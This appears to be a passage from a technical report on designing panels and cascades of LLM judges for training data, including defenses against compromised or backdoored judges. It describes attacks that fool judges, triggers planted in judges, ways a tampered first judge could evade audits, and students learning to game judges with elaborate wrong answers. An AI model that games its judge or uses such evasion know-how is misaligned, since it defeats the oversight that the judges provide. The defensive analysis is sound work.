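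The evidence comparing same-architecture and mixed panels is also weak. The 2025 paper printed success rates for both, but the thesis calls the weaker protection from models of one family a preliminary observation that a separate study still needs to quantify. The thesis also gives wider margins of error, such as 19.3% plus or minus 5.5 points for the panel of seven. Large mixed panels probably do resist injected instructions better than weak single judges, but these percentages are too uncertain to use in a risk estimate.

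### Whether an attack on one judge works on another

A panel offers little protection if the same text fools most of its members. Maloyan reports that attacks carry over from one open model to another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, and concludes that keeping a judge's architecture secret is no defense. The thesis repeats these figures from the 2025 paper, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

The carry-over rates are also weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they appear. A plain instruction that had fooled one open judge fooled another 62.6% of the time, but its average success rate against open judges was already 61.4%. The carry-over rates for two of the other attacks match their ordinary success rates just as closely. Knowing that one of these attacks had fooled one open judge was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would fool another. The rates were high because the open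 judges were easy to fool. Attacks found on open judges worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 22% to 35% of the time.

Attacks tuned to one judge's preferences seem to transfer poorly to other judges. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), researchers adjusted the style of answers until a particular judge scored them higher, then showed the same answers to other judges. Most of the attacks failed on the other judges, some of which had opposite preferences. This is the clearest evidence that a diverse panel helps, because a style that raises one judge's score may lower another's. The paper also suggests that an unusually high transfer rate between two models could indicate shared training data, which would give developers another way to check for common lineage.

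Other attacks transfer more easily between models from different developers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that images altered to fool a small Qwen model also fooled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), nearly empty answers fooled judges from several developers. GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35% of answers that contained only punctuation, while judges that the researchers had trained to resist such answers accepted almost none. When most judges share a weakness, training them or rejecting empty answers with a simple program makes more sense than adding more judges.

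Reinforcement learning could also undo some of the protection that diversity gives against tuned attacks. If a panel's majority determines the reward, training favors any text that wins a majority, including text that an attack on one judge would never have produced. So even if attacks tuned on one judge rarely fool the others, the panel may not withstand a student that trains against it for thousands of steps.

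### The missing experiment with a student

The case for using a diverse panel to defend against triggers still relies on arithmetic, because no published experiment seems to have trained a student on a panel in which one member has a trigger. Researchers have corrupted single judges, and they have corrupted random scores within panels. The closest work on triggers uses a single scorer. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes earlier studies in which attackers tampered with the human feedback used to train a reward model, and the language models trained with it then misbehaved when their input contained a particular word.

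A developer could run the missing experiment at small scale by training the same student three times: under a clean panel, under that panel with one triggered judge, and under the triggered judge alone. Comparing the three students on prompts with and without the trigger would show whether a signal of about +0.41 is enough to keep the student favoring the correct answers. The triggered items should include some on which the honest judges are weak, since an attacker would look for those first.

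## Who can supply a strong judge

Few companies can supply a frontier judge. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models available to customers. Meta, also American, may be a fourth. In May 2026, its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on a general capability index from the research organization Epoch AI, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 (156.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4). The margins of error overlap, so the order of the four is uncertain. None of the four companies released the weights of these models.

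The best open-weight model at the time was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 151.6. Chinese companies still lead among open-weight models, so a developer choosing on capability alone will get open-weight judges mostly from China and a frontier judge from another country.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public proprietary model to reach its score on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

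A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was only 64 days.

Other measurements give longer lags on some skills. In the table below, the last row is Raschka's figure and the others come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Published | Task | Lag of the best open-weight models |
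|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| May 29, 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 23, 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 16, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 3, 2026 | General capability | about 3 months |

Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. A developer's own labeling task is more like a private benchmark, so planning for the longer lag is safer.

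None of these studies measured judging, so a lag in months can't be converted into points of judging accuracy. *TASTE* showed, using research proposals, that a model can lead on general benchmarks and still judge near chance. The lag does suggest that if a frontier judge from mid-2026 was good enough for a task, an open-weight judge may be good enough now, but the developer would need to confirm this on their own test set.

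The choice is narrower for a developer who wants open-weight judges from outside China. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the same material on a seven-point scale. The only two open-weight models from outside China, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, so their ratings barely separated good material from bad. Ergo is more capable, but it came out on December 1, so there has been little time to test it as a judge.

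### What the terms and licenses allow

Verdicts are model outputs, and the large American suppliers all restrict using outputs to train other models.

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except for a "Permitted Exception". A customer who breaks this rule loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect damages such as lost profits. OpenAI's older business terms described one exception, for classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. A private preference model might count as a classifier, but a competing student trained on its scores probably wouldn't. A lawyer should review this question before anyone buys 180,000 labels. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists OpenAI's current business terms as dated January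 1, 2026, and had recorded no change to them by October 21.

Anthropic's restriction is broader. Its commercial terms, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, forbid using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Anthropic's usage policy of November 12, 2026 seems to go further. ConductAtlas summarizes it as prohibiting the use of outputs to train other AI models without prior authorization, whether or not those models compete with Claude. A buyer should check this summary against the policy itself.

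Google's terms for Gemini also restrict the development of competing models.

Licenses for open-weight models are usually much looser. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Zhipu's GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, the large Qwen3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as "unrestricted". But it classes Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, as "restricted use", so a developer has to check the license of each release. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and modification and has no clause about outputs.

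OpenAI offers both proprietary models and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so LLM-jp-4's developers could avoid the proprietary models and still use gpt-oss-120b as their judge.

### Losing access to a judge

Suppliers also decide who can be a customer. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy limits access by country, and OpenAI makes customers responsible for complying with sanctions and export controls. OpenAI can suspend a customer without notice if the law, a breach of the agreement or a security emergency requires it.

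Companies have used such powers against other AI developers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, and in August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API.

Frequent new versions are a more ordinary problem. Claude Fable 5 reached its place in Raschka's chart in June 2026, Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Fable 5.2 was leading by the start of December. A developer who spent June testing Fable 5 as a judge would have seen two successors by the end of the year. Suppliers also eventually retire old versions. OpenAI promises notice when an update "materially reduces" what its services can do. A new version that rates slightly longer answers higher probably wouldn't require notice, though it could still change what a student learns. If a supplier withdraws a judge halfway through a training run, the student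 gets its remaining rewards from a judge nobody has tested on the task.

Downloaded weights can't be withdrawn in this way, but someone still has to run them. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes at four bits each, before any working memory. The alternative is to pay a hosting company, which adds another party that could tamper with the judge. Hosting capacity can also run out, as it did at Moonshot. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Other companies can host a model once its weights are public, so an open-weight judge doesn't depend on a single company's capacity.

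### What remains for three buyers

A frontier laboratory such as Google trains student models that compete with Claude and GPT by any definition, so it can't use either as a judge without a special agreement with a rival. It can download Kimi or Ergo, but it would then be training its best model on the judgments of a model that is probably weaker. The natural choice is one of its own models. The laboratory then doesn't need an outside supplier and can inspect the judge's weights, but the judge is not independent of the student.

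A smaller developer has more freedom to use a frontier judge, depending on what it is building. A hospital that trains a model to sort incoming messages hardly competes with OpenAI, while a company selling a general assistant does. If ConductAtlas has summarized Anthropic's new usage policy correctly, both should ask Anthropic for written permission. Permission from one supplier is enough for a single frontier judge, but a panel drawn from three suppliers would take three negotiations. This is a practical reason, apart from cost, why panels of several frontier judges are rare. Open-weight judges need no negotiation, and enough developers release them to fill a panel of three or five, though some of the Chinese models may be less independent than they look because they are suspected of having learned from the same teacher models.

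An academic group usually wants to publish its data and its student model, and to let others repeat the work. Both are reasons to use downloaded judges, because a hosted judge may be gone when someone tries to reproduce the labels. A personal subscription is not a good way around the commercial terms, because Anthropic's consumer terms, which took effect in October 2025, forbid developing competing products, which they define to include training AI models.

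The main limit for a university is hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. If that still holds, a group with one good card could now run a judge with roughly the general ability of the best models from late 2025. Groups with access to a national computing center can run stronger judges.

### When the judge and the student share a lineage

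A laboratory that uses its own model as the judge often starts the student from the same base weights. As with DeepSeek-V4, one act of tampering can then affect both models. The judge may also share the student's blind spots and so miss some of the errors it is supposed to correct. Two 2026 studies examined a less obvious risk, that a judge passes on a preference unrelated to the items it labels.

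*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, March 2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student, which had no special preference, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The researchers told the judge that it loved a particular animal, then calculated how much more probable each continuation was under this instruction than under a neutral one. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. They trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO and asked it to pick a favorite from five animals.

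The student never saw an animal's name in training, and each label carried one bit of information. Its preference still moved, as shown here in points on the paper's preference measure:

| Judge's animal | Student trained on the labels | Student trained on reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

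The relevant number for a developer is the increase over an ordinary control student, in the second column, and for pandas it is close to zero. The last column shows the paper's headline effect, which involves reversed labels that a developer wouldn't train on.

The labeling procedure was also unusual. It subtracted the neutral score, which removes nearly everything except the hidden preference, and no one building a normal judge would do that. When Magistrali and colleagues instead had the judge choose between two answers in the usual way, the effect mostly disappeared. If the judge had only the instruction, students trained on its verdicts favored the animal less often than students trained on the reversed verdicts, for all three animals. Results were mixed for a judge that was also fine-tuned to favor the animal, with a clear effect for lions and the opposite effect for cats. The study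 therefore shows that one-bit labels can carry a hidden preference, but it is weak evidence that ordinary verdicts do.

### The same risk in reinforcement learning

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) dropped the subtraction. The students were very small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Training then favored the lists that scored above the average for their prompt.

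Training under any judge changes a student in many ways, so each run had a twin with the same starting weights and a judge that preferred a different animal. Let $B$ be the student's log-probability of naming the first animal minus that of naming the second, averaged over 40 test items. The measure of transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two runs:

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{first}}-\Delta B_{\text{second}}\right)$$

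Kim and Choi combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals into 48 settings. Two failed a check before training because the student too rarely wrote valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved toward the judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false positive. In two settings, they removed only the part of the reward on which the twin judges differed, and the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the judge's preference caused it.

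The effects were small. $S$ ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08 in the 17 settings. At $S = 0.035$, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the twin students by a factor of $e^{2S}$, or 1.07. If one student gave both names equal probability, the other would favor its judge's animal by about 52 to 48. In the twelve settings where the researchers sampled actual answers, no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

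A repeat of the experiment used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the student still wrote only meaningless lists. After 80 training steps, the student's preference had moved significantly in six of twelve settings, but in two of those six it moved away from the judge's preference. Where the students' implied choices followed the judge, they shifted by at most one percentage point. A longer run with a larger model might produce a larger shift, or the effect might fade, but nobody has published that test.

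The results for unrelated judges matter more for choosing a supplier. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting when the Llama student had a Qwen judge, or the reverse. They also detected none with 8-billion-parameter judges, even from the student's own family. Those judges' scores reflected the preference, but the judges favored different lists from the ones that would have passed it to the student. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the owl preference transferred only when the base models matched.

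The tests that detected no transfer could have missed it, especially since they used fewer repeated runs than many of the main tests. Pooled over all settings, though, the effect was clearly larger when judge and student were the same model. A laboratory limited to its own models therefore has a reason to choose a judge with different base weights from the student, such as a larger model trained separately. This wouldn't protect against an insider who can alter both models, or against the effects of training data that both models share.

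Both studies scored text by its probability, which ordinary judges don't do. When a same-model judge scored text this way, its scores had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the student's own probabilities, so most of the reward pushed the student toward what it was already likely to write.

### Whether judges favor their own answers

The more familiar worry about a laboratory's own judge is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above that of others. Recent work suggests that much of the measured effect comes from the method of measurement. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of observed self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard items.

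Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference in ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly picked 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, and every model then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points out of seven, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that could barely tell good selections from bad ones, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

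Judges gave higher ratings to selections labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Those selections averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for selections labeled as another model's. All ten judges shifted in this direction. This is easy to avoid by not mentioning in the judge's prompt which model wrote an answer.

The experiment couldn't test whether judges favor their own style of writing, because the models chose from ready-made sentences. In ordinary text a judge can recognize and favor its own style, which may partly explain the advantage that Awuni and colleagues found for a judge's own model family.

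A judge's bias toward the student's style matters less when the student wrote both answers in a pair, because it helps both about equally. If one answer comes from a different model, the bias can raise the student's reward without any improvement in quality. NVIDIA's setup was of this second kind, comparing each of its student's answers with a fixed outside answer. A laboratory that has to use its own judge can reduce the problem by comparing the student's answers only with each other.

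## Combining a strong judge with weaker independent ones

A developer who has one strong judge can add weaker ones from other companies in at least four ways: let them all vote, require a weaker judge to agree with the strong one, run a cheap judge before the strong one, or rotate among the judges. To compare these designs, we can assume that the strong judge is right on 90% of items, that each weaker judge is right on 80%, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.4.

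### Two weaker judges that can outvote the strong one

In a majority vote of one strong and two weaker judges, the strong judge's label stands unless both weaker judges pick the other answer. If all errors are unrelated, the weaker pair corrects the strong judge on 6.4% of items and wrongly overrules it on 3.6%, so the vote is right 92.8% of the time.

At a correlation of 0.4, this gain disappears. Two judges with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both wrong on a share

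$$e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The strong judge and either weaker one are then both wrong on 6.8% of items, and the two weaker judges are both wrong on 10.4%. If all three are wrong on a share $t$ of items, the vote is wrong on 24% − 2$t$. Since $t$ must be between 3.6% and 6.8%, the vote is between 83.2% and 89.6% accurate. Even at best, it is slightly less accurate than the strong judge alone, and when the two weaker judges overrule the strong one, they are wrong more often than right. Reese and colleagues' panel on psychosis likewise gained nothing from letting two weaker models vote alongside Gemini.

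In return, an attacker must now control two judges to dictate the label on every triggered item. An attacker who controls only the strong judge gets the wrong label on 29.6% of triggered items, the same rate as an attacker who controls one judge in a panel of three weaker judges. An attacker who controls only a weaker judge gets it on 23.2%, because the strong judge is one of the two judges they don't control.

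### Keeping a label only if a weaker judge agrees

The agreement design needs just two judges, one strong and one weaker. Both label every item, and the developer keeps the label if they agree. If they disagree, the developer discards the item or sends it to another judge or a person.

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Only the strong judge right | 18.0% | 13.2% |
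| Only the weaker judge right | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Both wrong | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Items kept | 74.0% | 83.6% |
| Kept labels that are right | 97.3% | 91.9% |

If the judges' errors are independent, the filter removes most of the strong judge's mistakes, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it removes less than a third and raises accuracy by only two points. In a dataset the size of Anthropic's harmlessness set, the judges would disagree on about 30,000 of 182,831 items, and the strong judge would be right on four out of five of those.

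Discarding 30,000 items to gain two points is not worthwhile if accuracy is all that matters. By the formula for random errors, the remaining 153,000 labels are about as useful to the student as 167,000 unfiltered labels from the strong judge, so the developer would have done better to keep all the items. Escalating disputed items to people helps more than discarding them. If people label every one correctly, overall accuracy rises to 93.2%, but no higher, because both judges get the other 6.8% of items wrong.

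The better reason for the design is security. Suppose an attacker has altered the strong judge so that it mislabels triggered items. The weaker judge is right 80% of the time, and it disagrees with the strong judge whenever it is right. Of 183 triggered labels, about 146 are stopped and 37 get through, assuming that the triggered items are no harder than average. On a subject where the weaker judge is right only 60% of the time, about 73 would get through. To be sure of getting the wrong label accepted, the attacker would have to alter both judges, the same number as in a majority vote of three.

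The attack's effect on the student depends heavily on what the developer does with the 146 disputed items. If the developer discards them, the only triggered items left in the dataset are the 37 with wrong labels. The student then sees fewer examples of what the attacker wants it to learn, but none that contradict them. If a trustworthy person labels the 146, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about four to one. The average signal on triggered items is then +0.6, better than the +0.41 from a majority vote of three judges with one compromised.

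Discarding items when the judges disagree also gives either judge a veto. A compromised weaker judge can't choose the final label, but it can suppress items by disagreeing. If it votes against every warning about ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs, the strong judge's correct labels, 90% of the total, all drop out. The remaining items, about 18 of 183, are the ones the strong judge got wrong. The footprint is therefore one for removing a subject from the training data, but two for deciding its labels. Tracking the share of discarded items by subject would reveal a crude version of this attack, since a rate of 90% stands out against an average of 16%.

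Developers already use this design for quality control. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, to score training pairs on four criteria. A pair was kept if both judges approved it and gave no score below 3 out of 5, and it was reviewed by hand if they disagreed about keeping it. Google's safety filter stopped Gemini from reading some of the adversarial examples, so only GPT-4o judged those. An attacker could exploit the same gap by adding text that one judge refuses to process, so a missing verdict should count as a disagreement.

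Filtering also changes which examples the student trains on. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, kept only pairs on which all its AI judges agreed. Among pairs with a clear human preference, the kept labels matched that preference 77.4% of the time and the discarded ones 57.9%. The filter works, but largely by removing close calls, and the student may need some of them.

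A third option is to flip a disputed label instead of removing it. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) includes both versions, with GPT-4o as the judge that disputes existing labels. Flipping means the second judge always decides, so the final labels depend on that judge alone.

### Letting a cheap judge go first

A cascade saves money by calling the strong judge for only some items. A cheap judge gives every item a label and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the label is final. Otherwise, the strong judge labels the item, and its label replaces the cheap judge's.

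The cascade and the strong judge agree by construction on every escalated item. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the items the cheap judge keeps, as Rao and Callison-Burch show with a short identity:

$$a_{\text{cascade}}-a_{\text{strong}}=s_{\text{kept}}\left(a_{\text{cheap}}^{\text{kept}}-a_{\text{strong}}^{\text{kept}}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{kept}}$ is the share of items the cheap judge keeps, and the terms in brackets are the two judges' accuracies on those items. A cascade can beat its strong judge only if the cheap judge is more accurate than the strong one on these high-confidence items. In one of the paper's examples, exactly one judge was right on 17 of the escalated items, and Google's Gemini, the strong judge, was right on 16 of those. The cascade still scored 52.8%, below Gemini's 54.3%, because Gemini was also slightly more accurate on the kept items.

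Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev, from the company TypeSafe, as their cheap judge. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so it might make different mistakes from a language model that reasons first. They compared Jev with inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine test sets drawn from seven public benchmarks. The 5,003 judgments all had human labels, and their subjects included chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues.

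The three language models mostly repeated Jev's confident errors. On each of the seven sets that used graded scales, the researchers took Jev's twelve most confident errors and looked at the three models' verdicts. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about half expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected under independence. A cascade never escalates confident errors, and escalating these would seldom have helped.

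Some of these "errors" may be disputable labels. Where several people had rated an item, they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But disputable labels don't explain the errors on health advice. Physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

Because the judges shared so many errors, cascades had little to gain. The best cascade from Jev to an inexpensive model beat the best single judge by 2.7 points, but the researchers chose its threshold on the same items they used to score it. In the main runs, when they chose the threshold on half of the items and scored the other half, the largest average gain was 1.5 points. On six of the nine sets, the cascade was worse than the best single judge, by up to 7.3 points. Escalating to each company's more expensive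 model gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge of either price class.

The three language models' majority vote, or their median grade, did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the nine sets, and it trailed by 12.8 points on the essays. Adding Jev as a fourth voter produced no significant lead on any set. The comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose it by its accuracy on the same items. They also replayed recorded verdicts instead of running live cascades, and their second judges did not include the most capable commercial models.

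### A much stronger second judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tests a cascade in which Jev judges each pair first and passes it to GPT-6 Astra if Jev's confidence is below 0.9, a threshold set in advance. On RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary preference pairs, Jev and GPT-6 each scored 92.5% alone. On JudgeBench, which tests whether answers to hard questions are correct, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. On 1,610 new pairs, the cascade sent 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of those Jev had judged wrongly. It scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee.

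This result seems to contradict Rao and Callison-Burch because the two studies used different baselines. GPT-6 was the most expensive judge that Li, Miao and colleagues tested, but not the most accurate. On the full set of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, the cascade scored 93.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 94.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-6, the cascade scored 91.2% over three benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 91.1%. Neither study found a cascade to be much more accurate than the best single judge, but both found that it can keep most of a strong judge's accuracy for less money.

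How much a cascade saves depends on the task. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time. The cascade matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes an extreme case in which the first judge was close to chance and the cascade had to escalate between 92.3% and 100% of items.

A threshold that works on one kind of item can fail on another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the selection procedure produced a threshold of 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to select it came from JudgeBench. Li, Miao and colleagues recommend labeling about 100 items from the actual task and accepting a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss is within two points. In their simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points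 from about 45% to about 5%.

A confidence threshold does little to catch the first judge's confident mistakes unless it is set near certainty. Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. In reinforcement learning, a student could learn to write elaborate wrong answers that the first judge confidently accepts, and the strong judge would never see them.

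### Escalation with a guarantee

Some cascades come with a statistical guarantee. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method sets confidence thresholds so that the labels the cascade accepts will meet it. An item gets no label if none of the judges is confident about it.

Setting a threshold takes a few hundred human labels, usually 500 in the paper's experiments. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on items where its confidence meets that threshold. From this count, it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% probability. If the limit is within the target, the procedure tries a slightly looser threshold. At the first failure, it stops and keeps the previous threshold. For example, if 200 items pass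 a threshold and the target is at most 10% disagreement, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%. The gap between 7% and 10% allows for the chance that the sample understates the true disagreement rate.

Jung and colleagues estimated each judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times, each time with a few examples of an annotator's preferences to imitate, and averaging the results. Confidence was low if the imitated annotators disagreed. The researchers used this method because the judges' own stated confidence was too high to be much use.

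On a sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials and sent only 17.5% of its evaluations to GPT-4, but it labeled only 63.2% of the items. On summaries, with a target of 90%, it labeled 55.7%. People disagreed with each other more on the unlabeled items, so this filter, like the agreement design, tends to drop close calls. Prompting each judge five times made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once. With a single prompt per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still labeled 60.9%.

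Later work extends the method. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted comparisons and measures confidence by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for several judges voting together. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) deals with factual questions and has a judge with low confidence search the web and try again before passing the item to a person.

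*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the original method breaks down when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. The judge's probability is spread over all of them, so high confidence no longer reliably means fewer errors. With ten candidates and a target of 81%, cascades built with the original method met the target in only 64% to 76% of trials. The paper's version, which narrows the candidates to a shortlist and then picks from it, met the target in 91% to 95% of trials. This matters for pipelines in which the student writes many answers to each prompt.

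All these guarantees assume that future items resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. Jung and colleagues' cascade still met its targets when the answers came from different models than the ones that wrote the calibration answers. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the student keeps changing in response to the judge, so a careful developer would collect new human labels during training.

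### When the first judge is the compromised one

An attacker can control a cascade's labels by altering only the first judge. If that judge gives the attacker's label with high confidence, the strong judge never sees the item. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that tampering can control a model's reported confidence without changing its answers, although its tests lowered confidence, which in a cascade would send items to the strong judge unnecessarily. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) makes the general point that a cascade can be weaker than its strongest model because items settled early never reach that model.

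The strong judge is a second point of failure. If an attacker compromises it, they control only the triggered items that reach it, about 58 of 183 at the 31.5% escalation rate in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. A developer who puts a cheap, less well-guarded judge in front of a frontier judge saves money but gives attackers an extra target. The cheap judge is also a more valuable target than the frontier judge.

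Statistical guarantees offer no more protection here than a test of average accuracy. A guarantee of 90% agreement allows 100 errors per thousand items, and a trigger that affects one item in a thousand accounts for only one of them.

Random audits are a better defense. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev reported complete confidence on 2,332 items, and GPT-6 gave a different verdict on only two. Suppose a developer sends the strong judge a random 5% of the fully confident items from a dataset of Anthropic's size. If about half of all items are fully confident, the audit covers about 4,400 and should find around four ordinary disagreements. A compromised first judge with 183 triggered items would add about nine more, all sharing a feature. An attacker who knows about the audit could have the judge report 95% confidence instead, where ordinary disagreements are more frequent and nine extra ones are harder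 to notice.

### Drawing one judge at random

In a rotation, each item goes to one judge chosen at random. With one strong and two weaker judges, the labels are right 83.3% of the time, which is the average of the three judges' accuracies. The main advantage of rotation is that it needs only one verdict per item.

An attacker who controls one of the three judges controls a third of the triggered labels, or about 61 of 183. The honest judges also make some mistakes, so if the strong judge is the compromised one, about 85 of the 183 labels are wrong. The average signal on triggered items is then +0.07, which is almost no signal toward the right answer, though it doesn't teach the student the wrong one. A majority vote of the same three judges would leave a signal of +0.41 but would need three times as many verdicts.

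The choice of judge for each item has to be unpredictable. If the developer assigns items by a fixed rule, such as a hash of the prompt's text, an attacker who can plant prompts could reword each one until the rule picks the compromised judge. When judges give scores in reinforcement learning, all answers to the same prompt should go to the same judge. Otherwise, an answer could get a higher reward than the others just because its judge scores more generously.

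Under rotation, only one judge labels each item, so there is no second verdict to help flag an individual label as suspicious. Rotation does create a randomized experiment, because each judge gets a similar mix of items. In the ibuprofen example, the compromised judge would favor the brand on all 61 of its triggered items, while an honest judge with 80% accuracy would favor it on about 12 of 61. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the developer will see it only after sorting the labels by brand.

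## Pricing the designs and comparing them on one job

Suppose a developer has a million pairs of answers to label. They can use one frontier judge, three weaker judges that vote, or a frontier judge and a weaker one that must agree. Companies that host models charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. The bill is

$$C=N\,r\sum_{j}\frac{t_j^{\text{in}}\,p_j^{\text{in}}+t_j^{\text{out}}\,p_j^{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

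Here $N$ is the number of items and $r$ is the number of verdicts each judge returns per item. Judge $j$ uses $t_j$ tokens per verdict at a price of $p_j$ per million tokens.

In this example, a judge reads 1,500 tokens per verdict: 300 of instructions, 200 of the user's prompt and 500 for each of the two answers. It then writes 500 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, judging a million pairs costs 1,500 × $8 + 500 × $40, or $32,000. Showing the judge every pair in both orders costs $64,000.

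### Prices in December 2026

The two leading models cost the same. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) gives the same prices for OpenAI's model. Both companies charge half price for batch jobs, which run in the background.

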